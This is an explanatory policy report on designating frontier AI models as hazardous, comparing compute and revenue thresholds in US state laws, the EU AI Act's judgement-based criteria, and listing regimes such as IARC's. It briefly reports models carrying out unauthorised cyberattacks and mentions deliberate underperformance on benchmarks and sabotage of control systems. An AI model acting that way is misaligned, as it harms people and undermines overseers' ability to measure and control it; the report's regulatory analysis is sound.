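# How regulators could designate frontier AI models as hazardous

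## What it means to designate an AI model as hazardous

Designation is an official decision that something belongs to a legal category. An authority, usually a government agency, compares a particular chemical, species, plot of land or AI model with criteria set by law or regulation. If the thing meets the criteria, whoever makes, owns or uses it faces duties or restrictions. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designates contaminated land when it adds a site to the Superfund list. Governments have recently begun to do something similar with AI. The European Union has a legal category for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". In the United States, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, created the category of "covered frontier model" for systems with advanced cyber capabilities.

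A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven in May 2026. By mid-June, the US government was reportedly placing export controls on two models from the AI developer Anthropic that Sexton had not named. A developer can retrain or replace a model within months, whereas older subjects of designation, such as benzene, stay the same after a regulator lists them. A regulator therefore has to decide which version of a model a designation covers and what happens when the developer changes it.

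### Hazard and risk

Hazard is the capacity to cause harm, while risk also accounts for how likely and how large the harm is in the conditions of use. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization body that classifies substances by whether they can cause cancer, bases its programme on this distinction. The preamble to its *Monographs* defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure (IARC, 2019). The agency identifies hazards even where the risk looks low, partly because exposure in many populations is unknown. Safety engineers make nearly the same distinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies their definitions to frontier AI, treating a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of the harm's probability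 and severity.

A model that can find and exploit software flaws is the same hazard on an isolated laboratory machine as on the open internet. The risk is far smaller on the isolated machine.

AI policies differ in whether they target hazard or risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, covered models with certain dangerous abilities even if the developer had added safeguards to stop customers from using them, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes. This is a hazard test, because safeguards lower the risk without removing the ability. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, contains a risk test. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill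 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Designating a model as hazardous also requires deciding which harms count. Feakins and colleagues reviewed proposals for AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. One group of researchers had set the threshold at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while another had included a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault, such as a model pursuing a goal that its developer specified badly, becomes a hazardous event only once the damage passes some figure, and who would choose that figure. The choice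 could change which models are designated, since a model might meet a threshold of 50 deaths but not one of thousands.

### What is listed, on what evidence, and by whom

Every regime has to choose what it covers, such as models, companies or uses. The EU category and Executive Order 14409 both apply to models. Other measures apply to companies. In February 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, after a dispute over military uses of its technology. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that one court permanently blocked a key designation and that an appeals court upheld another. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila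 Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A regime can also list uses. The EU AI Act, for instance, bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, and a small model can do that as well as a large one.

Sexton observes that rules on models will miss products such as OpenAI Codex and OpenClaw, which connect a model to tools so that it can operate a computer, and which carry their own dangers. A company-wide label can be too broad, covering a developer's harmless products along with the worrying one.

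*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* sorts the possible grounds for designation into five categories: technical inputs such as the amount of computation used in training, measured capabilities, risk, novelty, and the setting in which people use the model. Computation is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Capabilities generally become measurable only after training, and good tests of them are hard to build. Risk is even harder to measure. Regulators therefore tend to use computation as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. With each proxy, the rule can diverge further from the risk it is meant to address.

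Regulators could also designate a model as hazardous because it is novel. US chemicals law already works partly this way. The EPA keeps an inventory of substances that firms make or have made in the country, and treats any substance not on it as new. A novelty test for AI would cover models whose abilities regulators did not yet understand, and stop covering them as understanding improved. In practice, the test would still need a proxy for "not yet understood", or an official with the power to decide.

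Regulatory systems differ in who decides whether a model is designated. With a fixed computation threshold, the developer can calculate whether its model exceeds it. The EU gives the European Commission the power to designate. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other officials. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but a developer that declines to cooperate with the government can still have its model designated. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the label itself "isn't voluntary at all" in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026).

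### The steps of a listing procedure

Listing procedures tend to follow the same stages. Someone nominates a candidate, and staff collect evidence. Staff or outside experts then score or judge the case, others review the result, and the authority publishes it. The affected party may challenge the decision, and the authority may eventually remove the item from the list.

IARC illustrates the early stages well, although it leaves the duties to governments, which use its classifications when they write their own rules. About every five years, it convenes an advisory group to recommend agents for review. Scientists and government agencies can nominate candidates, as can members of the public since 2003. Roughly a year before a review meeting, IARC announces a preliminary list of agents and calls for data and experts. Two months before the meeting, it publishes the participants' names and a summary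 of their declared interests so that outsiders can point out undeclared conflicts.

The experts then meet for about eight days. Subgroups review the drafts on human studies, animal studies, biological mechanisms and exposure, and then the full working group meets to agree on the classification. IARC staff can clarify the rules but have no part in the evaluation. Experts with a conflict of interest can attend as "invited specialists," who join the discussion but don't draft the text on the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. An AI regulator would probably need a similar arrangement, since many of the people who know a frontier model best work for the company that built it.

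Current US practice differs from IARC's most in publication. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers.

The FRONTIER Act is more instructive than IARC on how a designation could be challenged or removed. A developer could ask for an expedited hearing at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it. IARC classifications do not expire. IARC reopens a classification when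 new evidence warrants it, and a new working group then considers both the old and new evidence.

### Criterion, weight, cut-off and evidence grade

A restaurant inspection can illustrate the terms used to describe the judging stage. Suppose a city's inspectors check kitchens for vermin, warm refrigerators, missing handwashing facilities and broken floors. Each of these is a criterion, a property that someone judges. The city gives vermin 40 points, warm refrigerators 30, missing handwashing facilities 20 and a broken floor 10. These points are the weights, which set how much each criterion counts in the total. The cut-off is the total at which the city closes the kitchen, say 50.

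A kitchen with mice and a broken floor scores 50 and closes, while one with warm refrigerators and a broken floor scores 40 and stays open. If the city lowers the cut-off to 40, both close, though neither kitchen has changed. Changing the weights can also change which kitchens close. If a broken floor counted for 5 points instead of 10, the kitchen with mice would score 45 and stay open under the original cut-off.

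An evidence grade is a label for how strongly the evidence supports a finding. An inspector who photographs droppings behind the oven has stronger evidence of mice than one who has only an anonymous phone call, so the first finding might earn the grade "sufficient" and the second "limited" or "inadequate". The grade measures confidence in the finding, but people easily mistake it for a measure of danger. IARC (2018) explains that its classifications indicate how strong the evidence is that an agent can cause cancer, not how likely cancer is at a particular exposure. A weak carcinogen with decades of good studies behind it can therefore be in a higher category than a potent one that scientists have barely examined.

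### False positives and false negatives

A false positive occurs when the authority designates a harmless model. The developer loses time and money, and everyone who would have used the model has to wait. Some of those users are defenders, because a model that finds security flaws also helps people fix them. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 give an idea of how long the wait could be. Harris and Cho report that the Commerce Department imposed them on 12 June 2026 and that they ended on 30 June. Whether or not the controls were warranted, 18 days is a noticeable delay in a field where developers release new models every few months. Vague criteria also burden companies whose models are never designated, since those unsure of their position may comply with rules that do not apply to them.

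A false negative is a dangerous model that escapes designation and reaches users without special treatment. The harm from such errors is so far largely a forecast. The law firm Baker Botts noted in November 2026 that none of the incidents AI laboratories had recently disclosed had involved widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. That is some reason for caution about heavy restrictions, but it is weak evidence about the next generation of models. A false negative can also be harder to undo than a false positive. An authority can lift a mistaken restriction in a day, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the files needed to run it.

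When hazardous models are rare, even an accurate test can flag more harmless models than hazardous ones. Suppose 4 of 200 models are hazardous, and a test is right 95 per cent of the time for hazardous and harmless models alike. It will probably catch all 4, but it will also flag about 10 of the 196 harmless models, so most of the designations will be mistaken. Requiring stronger evidence of hazard before flagging a model would generally reduce these mistakes, but it would also make the same test more likely to miss a hazardous model.

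Legislators make this trade-off even when they don't quantify it. In May 2024 the California Senate passed a version of SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, that covered models above a computation threshold and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those. The second test guarded against false negatives, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which exempted cheaper models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

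### The dispute in 2026

The question became pressing in 2026 because frontier models could threaten computer security. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that some models carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Sexton reports that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their latest models to selected organisations so that those organisations could fix their software first. On 2 December, three US agencies said AI developers had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

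Congress has several proposals before it but, according to AP, no clear consensus. Their terms are still changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act.

There are five main approaches to designating a model as hazardous. California and New York use a fixed threshold, and their laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The EU combines a lower threshold with criteria that officials apply by judgement. Under a weighted score, regulators would give a model points for each relevant property and designate it if the total reached a set level, much as the EPA scores polluted land. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified federal benchmark of cyber ability. Under the fifth approach, the government would step in only on a finding of imminent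 danger. In the version that Anthropic has drafted and shared with members of Congress, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Supporters of these positions disagree about whether anyone can grade evidence of AI hazard as IARC grades evidence on carcinogens, given how new the tests are. They also disagree about whether different reviewers would reach the same result from the same file. This is a central problem for any regime built on judgement, but it hardly affects a count of operations. Finally, they disagree about how outsiders can check a designation, contest it and have it withdrawn, which is much harder when the benchmark is secret.

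## Designation by a fixed line: training compute and company revenue

The simplest way to designate AI models is to set a numerical threshold and cover every model above it. Illinois has joined California and New York in setting the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the computation used to train a model. All three states also use the developer's annual revenue to decide which companies have the heavier duties.

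### The case for a fixed line

A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so it knows early whether a threshold will apply. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough computing power to meet the threshold, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The company can therefore prepare while the model is still in training.

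A threshold is also easy for a regulator to apply. The regulator doesn't have to convene experts or agree on what makes a model dangerous, and an agency with few AI specialists can work from the developer's training records. If the developer challenges the designation in court, the dispute is about whether the count is right, a much narrower question than whether the model is hazardous.

Officials who have discretion can use it to reward or punish companies. Hegseth's move against Anthropic followed a dispute with the company, so people may suspect his motive, whatever the move's merits. With a threshold fixed in statute, an official who disliked a company could not designate a model that fell below it. Legislators could still favour some companies when choosing the number, but they choose it in public and it applies to everyone.

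Perhaps the best argument for compute thresholds comes from two of their critics, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* argues that if a law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities or disclose them. A compute threshold doesn't discourage testing in this way, because skipping tests doesn't change how much compute a company used to train its model.

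### The lines in current texts

SB 53 calls any general-purpose model above the threshold a frontier model. A company that trains one must publish a short report when it releases the model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, the company is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments for each new frontier model, and report to the state on the risks of models it uses internally, normally every three months.

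A company's revenue is a poor measure of how hazardous its models are. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and revenue roughly indicates which companies can afford compliance staff. But a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid the heavier duties.

New York's RAISE Act originally paired the 10^26 threshold with a minimum of $100 million in training costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the cost test, adopts California's compute and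 revenue thresholds, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same compute and revenue lines. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law also requires a yearly independent audit of each large frontier developer's compliance, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a first in US law. The audits apply only to companies that already count as large frontier developers, so they would not catch a company that had wrongly decided it wasn't one.

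US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Their bill has the same compute threshold and no revenue line, but crossing the threshold has much heavier consequences. The developer would have to enter its model in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and the model's parameters on request. It could not release the model without complying, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. The two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

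All four texts make their thresholds hard to change. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, considering whether a developer could determine its status before training, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

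Earlier texts were more flexible. Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions up to date, and the final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute figure starting in 2027. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that an agency can revise a regulation faster than legislators can amend a statute, but that a statute is harder to overturn in court. Making the line hard to change also protects it from political pressure, which is one of the main reasons for having a fixed line.

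### How to count training compute

Engineers usually estimate training compute at about six operations per parameter for each token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

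Suppose a developer trains a model with 800 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 4 per cent below the threshold, but the state laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer trains the model further by rewarding good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates from 2025 that training after the main run takes 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute. At 10 per cent, the total is 9.6 × 10^25 divided by 0.9, or about 1.07 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model in all three states.

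Near the threshold, whether a model is designated can depend on which computation the developer counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include computation that another model used to write training text, or work the developer repeats when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. A developer that used 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 3 × 10^24 to generate the text could argue that its model is above or below the threshold. If models one day keep learning after release, it will also be unclear when training ends.

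Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states will answer these questions differently, so that one state covers a model and another does not. California, New York and Illinois have reduced that risk by using almost the same wording, though their officials could still interpret it differently. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is less clear because it defines "computing power" to include the resources used to deploy and run models, but its threshold concerns the computing power used to train them. Lawyers could disagree about whether running a model counts toward the threshold.

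### Compute as a proxy for hazard

More training compute has generally produced more capable models. *Legal Considerations* reports that many people consider compute a better proxy for capability than parameter count or dataset size, because it tracks performance more closely and is hard to manipulate. But nobody derived the 10^26 threshold from evidence about danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no finding in the machine-learning literature shows that models above it are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047 treated the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

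The right compute threshold also depends on the harm. Biden's order used 10^26 operations for general-purpose models but 10^23, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

OpenAI exposed a weakness in the proxy in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, by releasing o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and coding ability matters for cyberattacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They cite a Microsoft paper's estimate that it has about 100 billion parameters, though they caution that the estimate could be mistaken. By the rule of thumb above, a model of that size would need about 167 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than eight times the amount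 in the worked example.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI's flagship model GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. This is an outside estimate, so it is weaker evidence than a published count. If it is right, ranking the two by compute would place the less capable model higher.

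Such reversals happen partly because training becomes more efficient, which the May 2024 version of SB 1047 tried to allow for. Suppose the computation needed to train a model with a given ability halves every year. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2028. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss the later models unless legislators lowered it.

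Another problem is that a model like o1 does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason after training, and the state laws don't count that computation. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, claimed in a 2024 lecture that this extra reasoning was akin to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note. A company's description of its own product is weak evidence for so large a number, but a far smaller gain would let a model below the threshold match one above it. A developer can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task, and the threshold doesn't account for what they can do together.

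The threshold is also too broad, and this problem will grow as computation gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Sexton cites a projection of 239 for 2030. Many of these will presumably be well behind the best models of the time, and a small agency would have to divide its attention among them. Sexton accepts compute as a workable proxy for now but wants a definition that officials can adjust, ideally one based on capabilities.

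Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that this growth makes the threshold less likely to miss the most powerful models, which will probably exceed any figure chosen today. But the threshold can still miss small, capable models. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, which states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

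### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, would apply the threshold to the company. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Unlike the states' revenue threshold, it would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no products to sell.

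They compare AI development with finance. US drug regulation attaches to individual products, which makes sense because a drug takes years to develop and does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Some of the dangers at an AI company likewise do not depend on the properties of any one model. For example, a foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models under control.

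Covering the company also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, and developers constantly modify their models. Under the Carnegie proposal, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its models.

A developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier an attempt would be obvious. SB 53 similarly counts the revenue of affiliates together. Ball and Ramakrishnan say less about what happens if cheap models from many developers become dangerous, and admit that they have no very good answer.

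Applying the $1 billion spending threshold also requires judgment, because someone must decide which spending has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model with broad, roughly human-level abilities. Accountants could reach quite different totals for a company that also builds search engines and phones. The threshold also identifies companies to supervise, so someone would still have to judge whether a particular model was hazardous.

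Legislators can combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could cover all of a company's risky activities once it had trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP, which they consider a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 already partly does this, since its framework has to cover internal governance and the security of unreleased models. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would base audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

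### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold is meant as a first filter to select models for closer examination, not to identify the hazardous ones. SB 53 fits this description fairly well. A developer that crosses both the compute and revenue lines must assess whether its model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the law does not presume that it has them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill likewise uses compute to select models for government testing.

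Assessing models after they cross the threshold is a good answer to the complaint that it covers too many of them. If a model is harmless, the assessment can establish that, and the developer has only had to do the paperwork. That burden is modest under SB 53. It would be heavier under the federal bill, where a harmless model would still have to go through the testing programme before release.

A first filter should sit low enough to catch nearly every hazardous model, even if it also catches many harmless ones, because the later assessment cannot identify hazardous models that the filter misses. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP comes closer to this, and officials there can also designate models below it. The state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and do not let officials designate models below it.

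### Why a consistent rule can still be wrong

A fixed threshold for training compute or company revenue lets different regulators reach the same decision about each model, but it can leave out hazardous models that fall below it.

With a compute threshold, too, everyone who sees the same training records will reach the same answer once the counting rules are settled. Nobody can guarantee that for criteria that officials apply by judgement. But the agreement shows only that they counted correctly. Under SB 1047, reviewers would probably all have placed o1-mini below the threshold without needing to know how well it could code.

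Recounting a model's training operations cannot show that the threshold is in the wrong place, whereas a second opinion can sometimes expose a mistake in a reviewer's judgement. Someone has to examine models below the threshold to learn how many hazardous ones it misses. The state laws do little to produce that evidence. California, for instance, encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold.

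## Designation by listed criteria and official judgement: the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk if it exceeds the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it. The Commission must consider seven criteria when making that decision. Providers, the companies that put models on the EU market under their own name, must then assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. This includes harm from cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

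### Two routes into the category

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets out two routes to designation. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. It also qualifies if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Under *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. The test is relative, so when the best models improve, a model that led last year may no longer qualify by capability, even though it can still write the same malicious code. The test identifies hazardous models only while they are the leading ones. If many ordinary models could one day help someone make a weapon, the test would leave most of them out. Those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would still be presumed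 to qualify, but their providers could argue that they had fallen behind the most advanced ones.

The European Commission's FAQ on the Act covers some of the counting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about compute thresholds. Compute used to generate synthetic training data counts unless the data is publicly accessible, but the provider doesn't have to count the compute used to train the model that generated the data. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

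For now, the Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. Officials therefore don't have to judge whether each update is big enough to count as a new model. The rule also means that a version released today can get an older model's grace period, because providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act.

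### Notification, exceptions and alerts

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes 10^25 FLOP or after the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before they start a large training run. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it finds out about it. The Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblower reports about breaches of the Act, which may help it find such cases.

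The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support. Evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced models can help the provider's case. Evidence of safeguards generally does not, because the Commission takes the view that safeguards may make a systemic risk acceptable but do not remove it. In this respect the EU test resembles the hazard test in Biden's 2023 order. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, so a provider cannot avoid them while the Commission considers its argument.

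If a model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the Commission does not expect its provider to notify it, and the provider has no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel's rules require at least a simple majority for an alert, which is 31 votes if all 60 members count.

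The European Commission's *Article 90* specifies that an alert has to give a contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. The panel can include information it has gathered itself. The Commission may investigate after informing a board of member-state representatives, but it doesn't have to designate the model.

The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 52 links designation to the first kind of alert. The panel may therefore start from a particular danger, but the Commission must decide using criteria that mostly concern the model's size, abilities and audience. A small model with one well-documented danger could prompt an alert but fit those criteria poorly.

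### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission must take seven criteria into account when it designates a model by the second route. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance company's copy of the text, has the full list:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training dataset, measured for example in tokens
- the training compute, in FLOP or as estimated from the cost, duration or energy use of training
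- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use
- whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
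- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives no weights for these criteria and no rule for combining them. Recital 111 calls only for an "overall assessment".

The first three criteria overlap a good deal, because parameter count and dataset size largely determine training compute, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. An official who weighted every criterion equally would in effect count the size of the training run three times. Autonomy, which may matter far more for some dangers, would be one item within the fifth criterion.

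The figure of 10,000 business users creates a presumption about one criterion, high impact through reach. It is not a second automatic threshold, because the Commission would still have to decide whether to designate the model. Officials could disagree about whether reach is enough on its own. Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities *or* impact, which gives some support to the view that it is, but the wording also gives some support to the view that an overall assessment has to cover the other six criteria. The annex sets no figure for ordinary end-users.

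Two officials could consider every criterion and still disagree about which of two hypothetical models to designate. The first model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It can operate a computer for days without supervision, and 400 businesses use it. The second took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and answers routine customer-service questions for 15,000 businesses. An official who cares most about autonomy would designate only the first, while one who cares most about reach would designate only the second.

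The Commission has given one hint about how it weighs the criteria. In its answers on AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as produce text, it says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in designation. But it calls its thinking on agents preliminary and doesn't specify in those answers how much autonomy is enough.

### Proposals for measuring capability and reach

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, has published outside research on how officials might apply these tests. The European Commission (2025) lists six studies, on subjects including compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and when a modified model becomes a new one. It says this work informed its guidelines on which models the Act covers.

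*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), the study most relevant to the first route, proposes replacing a long table of benchmark results with one or a few numbers for each model. It is part of the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Its method, principal components analysis, relies on scores tending to rise together, since a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too. The analyst collects many models' scores on many benchmarks and finds the weighted sum of scores that best spreads the models out. A new model's place on that scale indicates how close it is to the most advanced ones.

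Such a scale can miss a model that is unusually good at one dangerous task. In a simplified case with three benchmarks, for mathematics, coding and cyberattacks, the analysis might produce weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, with each score measured in standard deviations above the average model. An all-round model that scores 1.2 on everything gets 0.72 + 0.72 + 0.60 = 2.04. A specialist that is average at mathematics and coding but scores 3 on cyberattacks gets 1.5. If the leading models are at about 2, the all-round model qualifies and the specialist doesn't, even though the specialist is much better at cyberattacks. This can happen because the weights depend on how the scores vary together, not on how much damage each ability could do.

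This is a reasonable way to identify the most advanced general-purpose models, as the first route requires, but a poor way to find a particular hazard. Someone also has to choose the benchmarks and decide how close a model must score to the leading models to count as matching them. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that a multidisciplinary group of experts oversee the choice of benchmarks and that the method be updated every six months. They also suggest measures to stop companies from deliberately underperforming, a sensible precaution since a high score brings extra duties.

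*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring reach by the number of people who interact directly with a model. It focuses on harms such as bias, which can become serious when a model is widely used, whether or not it is at the frontier. This may be a better measure of use than the annex's count of registered users. One registered business might offer a model to a million customers, while another might use it for a few internal spreadsheets. A developer that publishes a model's files may also have no register of the people who run it.

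The JRC published both studies as outside work that does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Neither study binds the officials who would decide a case.

### What the Commission had done by late 2026

By late 2026 the Commission did not appear to have announced any designation under Annex XIII or published the list of models with systemic risk, which Article 52 requires subject to the protection of trade secrets. The category still contains models, because a model above the threshold enters it without a public decision. Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice on assessing and reducing systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

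The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model for testing, fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market, but it prefers to start with technical discussions with the provider. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. One set concerned the safety and security of models. The Commission did not name the recipients of that set, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

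These requests concern how providers run their models, so they are little guide to how officials would use the annex. No case has been decided, so a provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has only the annex's wording to judge whether the model might be designated.

### The Endangered Species Act

US regulators have designated species by listed criteria for much longer, under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Act defines a species as endangered if it is in danger of extinction in all or a significant portion of its range, and as threatened if it is likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, which handles most land and freshwater species, considers five factors: damage to the species' habitat or range, overuse for purposes such as trade or recreation, disease or predation, the inadequacy of existing regulation, and any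 other natural or human cause. The Act does not weight these factors, and any one can justify a listing. In 2015, for instance, the Service listed the northern long-eared bat as threatened mainly because of white-nose syndrome, a fungal disease.

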